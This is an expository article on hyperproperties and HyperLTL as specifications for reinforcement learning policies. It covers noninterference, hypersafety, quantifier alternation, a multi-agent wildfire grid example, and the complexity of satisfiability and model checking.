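# Hyperproperties as specifications for reinforcement learning control policies

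## What is a hyperproperty?

A hyperproperty is a requirement on the runs of a system taken together. Most requirements that engineers write are simpler and apply to each run separately. For example, one can check "the drone never flies into a fire zone" one flight at a time. But checking "changing the secret never changes what an observer sees" requires comparing runs with different secrets, because each run has only one secret.

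Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider coined the word "hyperproperty" in 2008, in work on a general theory of security policies. Particular hyperproperties are much older (Finkbeiner, 2025, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*). Security researchers had been studying the flow of secret information since the early 1980s. Engineers' notion of robustness, that a disturbance should not push a system far off its expected course, also involves comparing one run with another. More recently, researchers have begun to use hyperproperties as specifications in reinforcement learning. They write the requirement as a formula and train the agents to meet it, instead of tuning a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

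### Runs, policies and rewards

A *state* is a snapshot of a system at one moment. A *run* is the sequence of states the system passes through, together with the actions taken. A *trace* contains only the run's labels, in order. The labels at each step are the facts from a fixed list that are true at that step, such as "the drone is in cell f".

The usual model of an agent's environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for every possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action based on what it has seen. The choice may be deterministic or random.

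Each action also earns a number $R(s,a)$, the *reward*. The *return* of a run is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. The learner typically does not know the probabilities $P$. It follows a policy for one *episode*, adjusts the policy based on what happened, and tries again. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025), one of the two main frameworks for learning from hyperproperties, leaves the reward out of its definition of an MDP because its method computes the reward from the requirement.

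The following MDP is about the smallest in which a secret can leak. A fair coin toss sets a secret bit to 0 or 1. The agent sees the secret, prints 0 or 1, and the episode ends. An outside observer sees only the printed bit. If we write each trace as a pair (secret, output), the possible traces are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A policy is determined by $q_0$, the probability of printing 1 when the secret is 0, and $q_1$, the probability of printing 1 when the secret is 1. The agent copies the secret to the output if $q_0=0$ and $q_1=1$, and always prints 0 if $q_0=q_1=0$.

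### Sets of traces, and sets of sets of traces

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the standard definitions. It models a system as the non-empty set $T$ of all traces the system can produce. These traces are sequences of states, but the definitions also apply to sequences of labels because the paper leaves open what a state contains. Every trace is infinite, so a run that stops repeats its last state forever.

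A *trace property* $P$ is a set of acceptable traces. A system with trace set $T$ satisfies $P$ when all of its traces are acceptable, or $T \subseteq P$. Clarkson and Schneider's examples include "no write to the network after reading a file" and "every request eventually gets a response".

A *hyperproperty* $H$ is a set of sets of traces. Since a system is a set of traces, $H$ can be read as the list of systems that the requirement allows, and a system $T$ satisfies $H$ if $T \in H$. Any trace property $P$ has an equivalent hyperproperty, the collection of all subsets of $P$, which Clarkson and Schneider call its *lift*. The lift allows exactly the systems that satisfy $P$, so hyperproperties can express every trace property. They can also express many requirements that trace properties cannot. For example, the four traces of the printing machine give $2^4 = 16$ trace properties and $2^{16}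 = 65{,}536$ hyperproperties.

Some requirements that have nothing to do with secrecy are also hyperproperties but not trace properties. Suppose a service contract requires a mean response time of at most one second. If each run must meet that limit on its own, the requirement is a trace property. If the mean is taken over all runs, it is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the other runs are.

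### Why one trace at a time is not enough

The classic example is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models* for machines that take commands from several users. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Formally, if $p(w)$ is the command sequence $w$ with the first group's commands deleted, then for every $w$, each user in the second group must get the same outputs after $w$ as after $p(w)$. The definition therefore compares two runs, one with the first group's commands and one without.

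For the printing machine the corresponding demand is that the same outputs be possible whichever secret the machine drew. Consider the systems that have at least one trace for each secret. For each secret the possible outputs may be 0 only, 1 only, or both, so there are nine such systems, and three of them meet the demand:

- always print 0, with traces (0,0) and (1,0);
- always print 1, with traces (0,1) and (1,1);
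- print either bit whatever the secret, with all four traces.

For this machine, noninterference is that list of three sets.

The third system, the free printer, does not reveal the secret, since either secret could have produced any output an observer sees. The copier, whose traces are (0,0) and (1,1), reveals the secret completely. Suppose some trace property $P$ captured noninterference. It would have to accept the free printer, so all four of the free printer's traces would lie in $P$. These include both of the copier's traces, so $P$ would accept the copier too. Therefore, no test applied to single traces can accept the free printer and reject the copier.

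The same argument works for deterministic systems, but it needs two safe systems in place of the free printer. "Always print 0" and "always print 1" together produce all four traces. A trace property that accepts both systems must therefore contain all four traces, so it also accepts the copier.

The copier fails because its set of traces contains (0,0) but not (1,0). No single trace shows that (1,0) is missing, so detecting the failure requires checking the whole set.

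Noninterference has since become a family of requirements, and the free printer meets some but not others. *Observational determinism*, the strict version, requires that any two runs that start out looking alike to the public observer continue to look alike. The free printer fails it because its output varies. *Generalised noninterference* allows this variation, but requires that for any two traces $t_1$ and $t_2$ of the system there be a third with the secret inputs of $t_1$ and the public events of $t_2$. This is the requirement that picked out the three systems above for the printing machine. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons for allowing variation. Scheduling can make a system's behaviour vary harmlessly, and a modeller who does not know a system's probabilities may write down only what is possible.

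### Safety and liveness, one level up

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of trace property. A *safety* property rules out something bad, and a *liveness* property demands something good. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if every trace outside $P$ has a finite beginning with no continuation in $P$. For example, if a property forbids a program from reading the file and then writing to the network, nothing the program does later can undo a violation. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in $P$. The requirement that every request gets a response is a liveness property, because a request that has waited a million steps may still get one. Bowen Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that any trace property can be split into a safety part and a liveness part, so that a trace is acceptable exactly when it satisfies both.

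Clarkson and Schneider repeat the construction for sets of traces, replacing the finite beginning of one trace with an *observation*, a finite set $M$ of finite traces. A system $T$ extends $M$ if every trace in $M$ is the beginning of some trace in $T$. An observation can therefore be extended by continuing its traces or by adding new ones.

A hyperproperty is *hypersafety* if every system that violates it extends some observation $M$ such that all systems extending $M$ violate it. Observational determinism is hypersafety because two runs that look the same to the public observer at first and then show different outputs violate it, and adding more runs cannot remove the violation.

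A hyperproperty is *hyperliveness* if every observation extends to some system that satisfies it. Generalised noninterference is an example. Seeing the copier produce (0,0) and (1,1) does not refute it, because the machine might also produce (0,1) and (1,0), which would make it the free printer. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is hyperliveness too, because enough quick runs would bring any observed average under the limit.

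Goguen and Meseguer's original definition of noninterference falls between the two because it covers only deterministic machines. Clarkson and Schneider show that it is hypersafety when only such machines are considered.

This affects what can be learned from samples. Clarkson and Schneider describe an observer who can watch a black-box system, reset it at will and watch again, much as a learner collects episodes. A finite batch of episodes can refute a hypersafety requirement but can never strictly refute a hyperliveness one. If a trace has not appeared in a thousand episodes, that is evidence, but not proof, that the system cannot produce it. Finite episodes do ease the other difficulty, that a good thing may take forever to happen. *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the second of the two main learning frameworks, evaluates requirements on finite traces because every episode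 ends. If the request is still open at the end, the run has failed.

Hypersafety is also preserved when traces are removed. If a system satisfies a hypersafety requirement, so does every system made from some of its traces, because any observation that showed a violation in the smaller system would also have been available in the larger one. Trace properties (or their lifts) are preserved too, but generalised noninterference is not. This matters in an MDP because choosing a policy removes traces. Over all possible choices of action, the printing machine has four traces and satisfies generalised noninterference, but under the copying policy it has two and violates it. If the requirement is a trace property or hypersafety, checking that the environment as a whole satisfies it is therefore enough to show that every policy in it does. If the requirement is generalised noninterference, one has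 to check the policy itself.

### Violations that k traces exhibit

Any violation of observational determinism can be shown with at most two traces. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k-safety* if it is hypersafety and any violation can be shown with at most $k$ traces. Lifted safety properties are the case $k=1$. Their example for larger $k$ is secret sharing, in which a system splits a secret into $k$ shares and anyone who holds all the shares can rebuild it. The requirement that the system never output all $k$ shares across its runs is $k$-safety, since it may take $k$ runs, each of which outputs one share, to show a violation. Requiring this for every $k$ at once is hypersafety but not $k$-safety for any fixed $k$.

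The point of the class is that one can reduce it to ordinary safety. From a system $S$ build the product $S^k$, whose traces come from running $k$ copies of $S$ side by side. Each trace of $S^k$ is $k$ traces of $S$ combined step by step into one trace of $k$-tuples, a *zipped* trace. Clarkson and Schneider prove that for every $k$-safety hyperproperty $\mathbf{K}$ there is a safety property $K$ such that

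$$S \text{ satisfies } \mathbf{K} \iff S^k \text{ satisfies } K.$$

To construct $K$, we collect all the observations of at most $k$ traces that establish a violation, and zip each into a single finite trace of tuples. $K$ contains every zipped trace that does not begin with one of these zipped observations. For the printing machine and observational determinism, $K$ is the property that the two outputs never differ. The copier's product contains the pair of (0,0) and (1,1), whose outputs are 0 and 1, so the copier violates observational determinism.

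The standard methods for proving safety then apply to the product $S^k$, though it can have $n^k$ states if $S$ has $n$. Security researchers had already used the two-copy case, called *self-composition*, to verify that programs do not leak secrets. The theorem does not apply to hypersafety in general, or to hyperliveness at all. Later work by Schneider, *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, applies self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties.

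### Splitting any hyperproperty in two

Clarkson and Schneider prove a counterpart of the 1985 result about trace properties. They show that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a hypersafety and a hyperliveness requirement. To prove this for a hyperproperty $H$, let $\mathrm{Safe}(H)$ be the set of systems $T$ such that every observation $T$ extends is also extended by some member of $H$. This set is hypersafety because any system outside it extends an observation that no member of $H$ extends. Let $\mathrm{Live}(H)$ contain the members of $H$ and every system outside $\mathrm{Safe}(H)$.

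This second set is hyperliveness. Take any observation. Either it extends to a member of $H$, which lies in $\mathrm{Live}(H)$, or it does not, in which case every system that extends it lies outside $\mathrm{Safe}(H)$ and so in $\mathrm{Live}(H)$ again. Finally, every member of $H$ belongs to $\mathrm{Safe}(H)$, so a system in both sets can only be a member of $H$:

$$\mathrm{Safe}(H) \cap \mathrm{Live}(H) = H.$$

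Clarkson and Schneider illustrate the mixture with a medical records system that must keep records confidential and must eventually notify patients whenever someone opens their file. The confidentiality requirement is hypersafety if it is interpreted as observational determinism, and the notification requirement is liveness. By the theorem, any requirement on sets of traces can be split in this way. The theorem does not provide a method for checking the parts, and in 2009 Clarkson and Schneider had a complete method only for $k$-safety.

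### Possible runs and probable runs

So far a system has been a set of traces. A policy in an MDP also determines the probability of each finite trace. As the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, fixing the policy turns the MDP into a *Markov chain*, a random process whose transition probabilities already include the agent's choices.

Those probabilities can reveal a secret even when the set of traces does not. For example, a noisy copier prints the secret nine times out of ten and the opposite bit otherwise, so $q_0 = 0.1$ and $q_1 = 0.9$. All four traces are possible, so it has the same set of traces as the free printer and satisfies generalised noninterference. But an observer who sees a 1 can raise their probability that the secret is 1 from 0.5 to 0.9. *Probabilistic noninterference* rules this out by requiring every public trace to have the same probability from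 all starting states that look the same to the public observer. Here that means $q_0 = q_1$.

| Policy | Possible traces | Output never varies | Same outputs possible for both secrets | Same output probabilities for both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always print 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | yes | yes | yes |
| Toss a fair coin | all four | no | yes | yes |
| Noisy copier | all four | no | yes | no |
| Copier | (0,0), (1,1) | no | no | no |

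Clarkson and Schneider express probabilistic requirements as hyperproperties by including the transition probabilities in the states, so that a trace records how likely each step was. A set of such traces then determines the distribution, and probabilistic noninterference becomes a hyperproperty (hypersafety, if the state space is finite). A learner who does not know the probabilities cannot observe them in an episode, so for learning, requirements on the distribution remain very different from requirements on the set of traces alone. The two also need different notations. The usual temporal logics for probabilistic systems refer to one path at a time, and *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduced a logic that can relate the probabilities of several paths.

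Expected return is itself a quantity of the probabilistic sort, since it averages over all the runs of a policy. It might seem, then, that an ordinary reward could express noninterference after all. On the printing machine it cannot. Let $r(\text{secret},\text{output})$ be any reward on single traces. Since the two secrets are equally likely, the expected rewards of the four deterministic policies satisfy

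$$\text{always 0} + \text{always 1} = \text{copier} + \text{reverse copier},$$

because each side adds up all four values of $r$ and halves the total. Suppose the two constant policies, both perfectly safe, are both optimal. Then the right-hand side is twice the optimum, and neither term can exceed the optimum, so the copier is optimal too. A reward on single traces that ranks every safe policy at the top also puts the leaking one there. This is the earlier argument about trace properties over again, with averages in place of sets.

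Scoring runs jointly avoids the problem. Hsu and colleagues look for policies, one for each run that the requirement mentions, that maximise the probability that the resulting traces together satisfy it. On the printing machine one could run the agent once with each secret and require the two outputs to agree. The probability of agreement is

$$q_0 q_1 + (1-q_0)(1-q_1),$$

which multiplies the two numbers together, as no average over single runs can. It equals 1 for the constant policies, 0.18 for the noisy copier and 0 for the copier. For the fair coin, which leaks nothing at all, it is 0.5. Maximising the probability that sampled runs satisfy "the outputs agree" therefore favours policies whose output never varies, and it marks down a policy that meets probabilistic noninterference perfectly.

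## How is a hyperproperty written as a formula?

A computer can check a requirement such as "the two outputs agree", or calculate a reward from it, only if the requirement is written in exact notation. Both learning frameworks, HypRL and HyPOLE, use HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014). HyperLTL adds quantifiers over traces to linear temporal logic (LTL), Amir Pnueli's 1977 notation for single traces.

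### LTL on one trace

The smallest LTL formula is an *atomic proposition*, one fact from the list of possible labels. If $t(i)$ is the set of labels at step $i$ of a trace $t$, the proposition $a$ holds at step $i$ when $a \in t(i)$. Larger formulas use the ordinary connectives $\neg$ (not), $\wedge$ (and), $\vee$ (or), $\to$ (implies) and $\leftrightarrow$ (has the same truth value as), together with two temporal operators:

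- $\mathbf{X}\,\psi$, "next", holds at step $i$ if $\psi$ holds at step $i+1$.
- $\psi_1\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi_2$, "until", holds at step $i$ if $\psi_2$ holds at some step $k \ge i$ and $\psi_1$ holds at every step from $i$ up to, but not including, $k$.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Under this definition of "until", $\psi_2$ must hold at some step, and $\psi_1$ may be false at that step.

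"Eventually", $\mathbf{F}\,\psi$, is short for $\text{true}\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$. "Always", $\mathbf{G}\,\psi$, is short for $\neg\mathbf{F}\,\neg\psi$. The requirement that every request eventually gets a response is $\mathbf{G}(\text{request} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{response})$, and the ban on writing to the network after reading the file is $\mathbf{G}(\text{read} \to \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{write})$. The HypRL and HyPOLE papers write $\bigcirc$, $\Diamond$ and $\Box$ for $\mathbf{X}$, $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{G}$.

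Pnueli's LTL is defined over infinite traces, but a learner's episodes end. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi gave LTL a finite-trace meaning that changes only the temporal clauses. In the version given in *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026), $\mathbf{X}\,\psi$ also requires a next step, and "until" requires $\psi_2$ to hold by the last step of the trace. At the last step, therefore, $\mathbf{X}\,\psi$ is false whatever $\psi$ is, and "not next $\psi$" no longer means the same as "next, not $\psi$". *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) lists among the usual shorthands a "weak next" operator, which is true at the last step.

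Some formulas mean something very different on finite traces than on infinite ones. On an infinite trace, $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,\text{base}$ requires a drone to return to base infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires only that the drone be at base at the last step, because "eventually" at the last step can only refer to that step. Requiring regular visits within an episode takes a different formula, such as one that limits the number of steps between visits.

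### Adding quantifiers over traces

A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers and continues with an LTL formula in which every proposition has a trace variable attached:

$$\varphi ::= \exists\tau.\,\varphi \mid \forall\tau.\,\varphi \mid \psi$$
$$\psi ::= p_\tau \mid \neg\psi \mid \psi\vee\psi \mid \mathbf{X}\,\psi \mid \psi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$$

The first line defines a formula as either "there is a trace $\tau$ such that" or "for all traces $\tau$" followed by another formula, or a formula without quantifiers. In the second line, $p_\tau$ means that $p$ is true on trace $\tau$.

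To evaluate a formula on a set of traces $T$, we keep a record $\Pi$, initially empty, of which trace each variable stands for. The formula $\forall\tau.\,\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds for every trace of $T$ we could enter in $\Pi$ for $\tau$, and $\exists\tau.\,\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds for at least one. Once every variable has a trace, $p_\tau$ holds at step $i$ if $p$ is among the labels of $\Pi(\tau)$ at step $i$. The connectives and temporal operators work as in LTL, except that each step forward advances all the traces at once. An ordinary LTL requirement $\psi$ is the special case $\forall\tau.\,\psi$.

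Older logics such as CTL\* also quantify over paths, but they cannot compare two paths. Clarkson and colleagues illustrate this with the CTL\* formula "for all paths, for all paths, $\psi$". The second quantifier replaces the path that the first one picked, so $\psi$ can refer only to the second path. HyperLTL gives each trace its own variable, so $\psi$ can refer to both.

For finite traces, the rules for the end of a trace apply to the whole group, so every comparison stops at the end of the shortest trace, as Finkbeiner points out. If one run lasts three steps and another ten, $\mathbf{G}(o_{\tau_1} \leftrightarrow o_{\tau_2})$ compares only the first three outputs and misses a difference at the fourth. The papers also define "next" differently. Rafieioskouei and colleagues require every trace to have more than $i+1$ labels, while Hsu and colleagues print "at least $i+1$". Step numbers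 start at 0, so a trace with exactly $i+1$ labels has no step $i+1$, and the first version must be the intended one.

Moving all traces forward together also makes timing part of the comparison. If two runs produce the same outputs but one produces them a step later, $\mathbf{G}(o_{\tau_1} \leftrightarrow o_{\tau_2})$ is false. That is right if the observer has a clock and too strict otherwise. Asynchronous HyperLTL lets a formula vary the speed at which each trace advances, but Regaud and Zimmermann (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Asynchronous HyperLTL* that checking a finite system against such formulas is as hard as deciding truth in second-order arithmetic, which no algorithm can do.

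### Noninterference as a formula

Let $h$ be a secret input, $l$ a public input and $o$ a public output, each either true or false. Observational determinism is

$$\forall\tau_1.\forall\tau_2.\;(l_{\tau_1}\leftrightarrow l_{\tau_2})\to\mathbf{G}(o_{\tau_1}\leftrightarrow o_{\tau_2}).$$

The formula means that for every pair of traces, if the public inputs agree at the start, the public outputs agree at every step. The printing machine has no public input, so the formula reduces to "the outputs of any two traces agree" for that machine.

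The closest HyperLTL counterpart of Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference is *noninference*. Instead of deleting the secret user's commands, it replaces the secret input with a dummy value, here "false":

$$\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\;\mathbf{G}\big(\neg h_{\tau_2}\wedge(l_{\tau_1}\leftrightarrow l_{\tau_2})\wedge(o_{\tau_1}\leftrightarrow o_{\tau_2})\big).$$

The property requires that for every trace there is a trace that looks the same to the public and has only dummy secrets. The free printer satisfies this requirement. The copier does not, because its trace (1,1) would need a matching trace (0,1), which the copier cannot produce.

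Generalised noninterference needs a third trace:

$$\forall\tau_1.\forall\tau_2.\exists\tau_3.\;\mathbf{G}\big((h_{\tau_1}\leftrightarrow h_{\tau_3})\wedge(l_{\tau_2}\leftrightarrow l_{\tau_3})\wedge(o_{\tau_2}\leftrightarrow o_{\tau_3})\big).$$

Here $\tau_3$ combines the secrets of $\tau_1$ with the public side of $\tau_2$. This requirement is stricter than noninference. For example, a printing machine with the traces (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) satisfies noninference, since each output is possible with the dummy secret 0. But it fails generalised noninference because the trace (1,1) is missing, so an observer who sees a 1 knows that the secret is 0.

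HyperLTL can also permit a limited leak. A password checker has to reveal whether a password was correct, so Clarkson and colleagues weaken observational determinism to cover only pairs of runs in which the passwords are both correct or both wrong. To cap the leak at $n$ bits in a deterministic program with a uniformly distributed secret, they forbid any $2^n+1$ traces with the same public input and pairwise different outputs. This rejects the copier when $n=0$ and accepts it when $n=1$, because the copier leaks one bit. But the formula grows exponentially with $n$, and a cap of ten bits needs 1,025 trace variables.

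### The wildfire example

Hsu and colleagues use HyperLTL for a task with no secrets in it. A firefighter and a medic start in cell $a$ of a three-by-three grid:

$$\begin{matrix} g & h & i\\ d & e & f\\ a & b & c \end{matrix}$$

Cells $c$, $f$ and $i$ are on fire, and there are victims in $f$ and $g$. The firefighter must extinguish every fire, and the medic must rescue both victims. The two must also stay within two cells of each other, and the medic must not enter a burning cell. With $\tau_1$ for the firefighter's trace and $\tau_2$ for the medic's, the requirement is

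$$\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\;(\psi_{\text{fire}}\wedge\psi_{\text{save}}\wedge\psi_{\text{dist}}\wedge\psi_{\text{safe}}).$$

| Part | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| $\psi_{\text{fire}}$ | $\mathbf{F}\,i_{\tau_1}\wedge\mathbf{F}\,f_{\tau_1}\wedge\mathbf{F}\,c_{\tau_1}$ | The firefighter eventually reaches i, eventually reaches f and eventually reaches c. |
| $\psi_{\text{save}}$ | $\mathbf{F}\,g_{\tau_2}\wedge\mathbf{F}\,f_{\tau_2}$ | The medic eventually reaches g and eventually reaches f. |
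| $\psi_{\text{dist}}$ | $\mathbf{G}(\text{distance}(\tau_1,\tau_2)<3)$ | At every step the two are fewer than three cells apart. |
| $\psi_{\text{safe}}$ | $(\neg i_{\tau_2}\mathbf{U}\,i_{\tau_1})\wedge(\neg f_{\tau_2}\mathbf{U}\,f_{\tau_1})\wedge(\neg c_{\tau_2}\mathbf{U}\,c_{\tau_1})$ | The medic stays out of i until the firefighter reaches i, and likewise for f and c. |

The whole formula means that for every run of the firefighter there is a run of the medic such that all four parts hold. Reaching a cell counts as putting out its fire or rescuing its victim. Distance is the number of moves between two cells, so $c$ and $g$ are four moves apart.

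The first two parts each concern one agent and could be written in plain LTL. The other two compare the agents step by step. The first part is redundant because "until" requires its second half to come true. If the medic stays out of $i$ until the firefighter reaches $i$, the firefighter must reach $i$.

The obvious plan breaks the distance rule. If the firefighter goes a-b-c while the medic heads straight for the victim in $g$ by a-d-g, they are four cells apart at step 2. The following pair of runs meets all four parts:

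- firefighter: a-b-c-f-i-h-i
- medic: a-b-e-f-e-h-g

Their distances are 0, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and 2. They enter $f$ together at step 3. "Until" allows this because the medic only has to stay out of $f$ before that step. The medic reaches the second victim at step 6.

Hsu and colleagues also describe a less efficient medic, who paces a-d-a-d-g while waiting for the firefighter to come back into range. That medic can continue through $h$ and $e$ to reach $f$ at step 7, and the runs still satisfy the formula. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the formula alone does not favour the faster medic. Any preference for speed must come from a deadline in the formula or the learning method.

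The quantifiers in this example differ slightly from those in the original logic, where every variable ranges over the same set of traces. Here $\tau_1$ must range over the firefighter's runs and $\tau_2$ over the medic's. If both ranged over one pooled set, the formula would require the medic's runs to reach every fire too. The definition by Rafieioskouei and colleagues gives each variable its own set of traces.

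### "For all, for all" and "for all, there is"

A formula has *quantifier alternation* if it mixes "for all" and "there is". Rafieioskouei and colleagues illustrate the effect of alternation with integers. "For all $x$ and all $y$, $x<y$" is false, but "for all $x$ there is a $y$ with $x<y$" is true, since $y$ can be $x+1$. A function that gives a suitable $y$ for each $x$ is called a *Skolem function*.

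They then give a small example on the wildfire grid. The two agents must stay fewer than three cells apart until the firefighter reaches $i$:

$$\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\;\big(\text{distance}(\tau_1,\tau_2)<3\big)\;\mathbf{U}\;i_{\tau_1}.$$

The firefighter has two runs and the medic has two, which makes four pairs.

| Firefighter | Medic | Distance at steps 0 to 4 | Complies |
|---|---|---|---|
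| a-b-c-f-i | a-d-g-d-d | 0, 2, 4, 2, 3 | no |
| a-b-c-f-i | a-b-e-f-i | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | yes |
| a-b-e-h-i | a-d-g-d-d | 0, 2, 2, 2, 3 | yes |
| a-b-e-h-i | a-b-e-f-i | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | yes |

The first pair fails at step 2, when the firefighter is in $c$ and the medic is in $g$. In the third row, the agents are three cells apart only at step 4, when the firefighter has reached $i$ and the distance rule no longer applies.

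"For all, there is" is true because each firefighter run has a complying medic run. "For all, for all" is false because one of the pairs fails. Rafieioskouei and colleagues nevertheless give "for all, for all" a satisfaction probability of 0.75, against 1 for "for all, there is". The 0.75 is the share of pairs that comply, which does not depend on the quantifiers. The 1 is the share of firefighter runs that have a complying medic run. The comparable figure for "for all, for all" would be 0.5, the share of firefighter runs that comply with every medic run. Because the two published numbers measure different things, the difference between them does not show how much easier one formula is to satisfy than the other.

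The example also satisfies the stronger formula "there is a medic run that works for all firefighter runs", because the medic's run a-b-e-f-i complies with both firefighter runs. The medic therefore does not have to adapt to the firefighter. In the integer example, $y$ does have to depend on $x$, because no single $y$ is greater than every $x$.

If the medic had only one possible run, "all medic runs" and "some medic run" would mean the same thing. The choice between $\forall\forall$ and $\forall\exists$ therefore matters only when the medic's policy or chance in the environment can produce more than one run.

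### Self-composition, and why alternation blocks it

A formula whose quantifiers are all "for all" reduces to LTL. The method is the self-composition already familiar from $k$-safety: zip the traces of two copies of the system, then replace the proposition $o_{\tau_1}$ with a new ordinary proposition $o_1$ ("the output of copy 1 is true"), and $o_{\tau_2}$ with $o_2$. The body of the formula is now plain LTL, and

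$$T\models\forall\tau_1.\forall\tau_2.\,\psi\iff\text{every zipped trace of two traces in }T\text{ satisfies }\psi.$$

For the printing machine, observational determinism becomes $\mathbf{G}(o_1\leftrightarrow o_2)$ on the doubled machine. Any LTL model checker can check this formula. Finkbeiner describes a tool, MCHyper, that does this for hardware by joining $k$ copies of a circuit to a small monitor circuit that recognises violations. Formulas with only "there is" quantifiers work the same way, except that one zipped trace satisfying the formula is enough.

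The reduction fails with mixed quantifiers. Suppose some test on single zipped traces captured "for all, there is". The system with all four pairs satisfies the formula, so the test would have to accept all four zipped traces, including the pair that strays too far apart. If we remove the medic's run a-b-e-f-i, the test would still accept the two remaining zipped traces, but the formula would be false because the firefighter's run a-b-c-f-i would no longer have a complying partner.

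Adding more copies would not help, because the same argument applies to any number of zipped traces. Checking a "for all, there is" formula requires grouping the zipped traces by the firefighter's run and looking for a good one in each group.

### What alternation costs

Alternation makes two of the logic's decision problems harder. *Satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether any non-empty set of traces satisfies a formula. If none does, the requirement contradicts itself and no policy can meet it. *Model checking* is the problem of deciding whether the traces of a particular system, whose transitions are all known, satisfy the formula.

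In *Deciding Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016) worked out which quantifier patterns make satisfiability decidable. If a formula has only "for all" quantifiers, it is enough to look for a single trace, because if a set of traces satisfies the formula, so does any one of its members alone. If it has only "there is" quantifiers, it is enough to look for a single zipped trace. Both cases are as hard as satisfiability for LTL, which is PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows polynomially with the length of the formula.

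Satisfiability is still decidable for formulas that begin with "there is" quantifiers and continue with "for all" quantifiers. One can substitute the "there is" traces for the "for all" variables in every possible combination. This makes the formula exponentially longer, and the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. The case is useful because it includes checking whether one "for all" formula implies another, such as whether one version of observational determinism implies another.

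Satisfiability is undecidable for formulas in which "there is" follows "for all". Finkbeiner and Hahn prove this with Post's correspondence problem. In this problem, each domino has a word on top and a word below, and the task is to decide whether copies of the given dominoes can be placed in a row so that the top and bottom rows spell the same word. No algorithm can decide this for every set of dominoes. Finkbeiner and Hahn give an example with the dominoes a/baa, ab/aa and bba/bb. Placing the third, second, third and first in a row gives "bbaabbbaa" on both top and bottom.

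The formula encodes rows of dominoes as traces. It requires some trace to spell the same word on top and bottom, and every non-empty trace to begin with a domino from the puzzle. It also requires that for every non-empty trace there is another trace equal to the first with its first domino removed, which needs quantifier alternation. Applied repeatedly, these requirements force every domino in the solution row to come from the puzzle. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

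Later work showed that satisfiability for full HyperLTL is $\Sigma^1_1$-complete, as Regaud and Zimmermann summarize. This is far harder than the halting problem, and even an unlimited search cannot confirm every satisfiable formula. Deciding whether some finite-state system satisfies a formula is $\Sigma^0_1$-complete, as hard as the halting problem. A search can check the finite systems one by one, stopping if it finds a suitable one, but it may otherwise run forever. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic* (2025) notes that "there is, for all" remains the largest pattern of quantifiers for which satisfiability is decidable.

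Model checking is always decidable, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of quantifier alternations. For $\forall\tau_1.\exists\tau_2.\,\psi$, the standard method translates $\psi$ into an automaton that reads pairs of traces. It combines this automaton with the system, so that the second trace is always one the system can produce, and then drops the second trace. The resulting automaton accepts exactly those first traces that have a partner, meaning a system trace that together with them satisfies $\psi$. Checking whether the system has a trace without a partner requires the *complement*, an automaton that accepts exactly the traces this one rejects, and the complement can be exponentially larger. Each further alternation requires another complement. Clarkson and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this growth, which is a tower of exponentials whose height rises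 with the number of alternations.

| Quantifiers | Satisfiability | Memory for model checking, as the system grows |
|---|---|---|
| only $\forall$, or only $\exists$ | PSPACE-complete | logarithmic |
| $\exists$ then $\forall$ | EXPSPACE-complete | polynomial |
| $\forall$ then $\exists$ | undecidable | polynomial |
| two alternations | undecidable | exponential |
| three alternations | undecidable | doubly exponential |

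The last column assumes a fixed formula and a state graph that may contain cycles. Finkbeiner also gives the complexity for simpler graphs, which matter for learning because every episode ends. If the state graph is a tree, logarithmic memory is enough for any fixed formula, however many alternations it has. But turning a graph with cycles into a tree of all possible episodes can make the number of states grow exponentially with episode length.

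Model checkers have improved considerably. In 2014, the prototype of Clarkson and colleagues handled systems of up to ten states in about ten seconds. In *OmegaHyper*, Pacheco (2026) tested a new model checker on 120 published benchmarks, using a laptop and a limit of 1,000 seconds per benchmark. It decided all but seven. In one case with two "for all" quantifiers and one "there is", the combined models had about $10^{15}$ reachable states. But only two of the 120 benchmarks have more than one alternation, so the results are limited evidence of how well the checker handles such formulas.

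A method for checking "for all, there is" formulas that takes less computation treats the formula as a game. One player builds the $\tau_1$ trace step by step, and the other answers each step with the next step of $\tau_2$. If the second player has a winning strategy, the formula holds. The formula can also hold when there is no winning strategy, as Finkbeiner explains, because the second player sees only the beginning of $\tau_1$, while the choice of $\tau_2$ in the formula can depend on all of it. Suppose the medic's first move had to match the firefighter's last. Every complete firefighter run in the environment might have a matching medic run, which would make the formula true, but a medic acting step by step could not reliably choose the first move without knowing the future.

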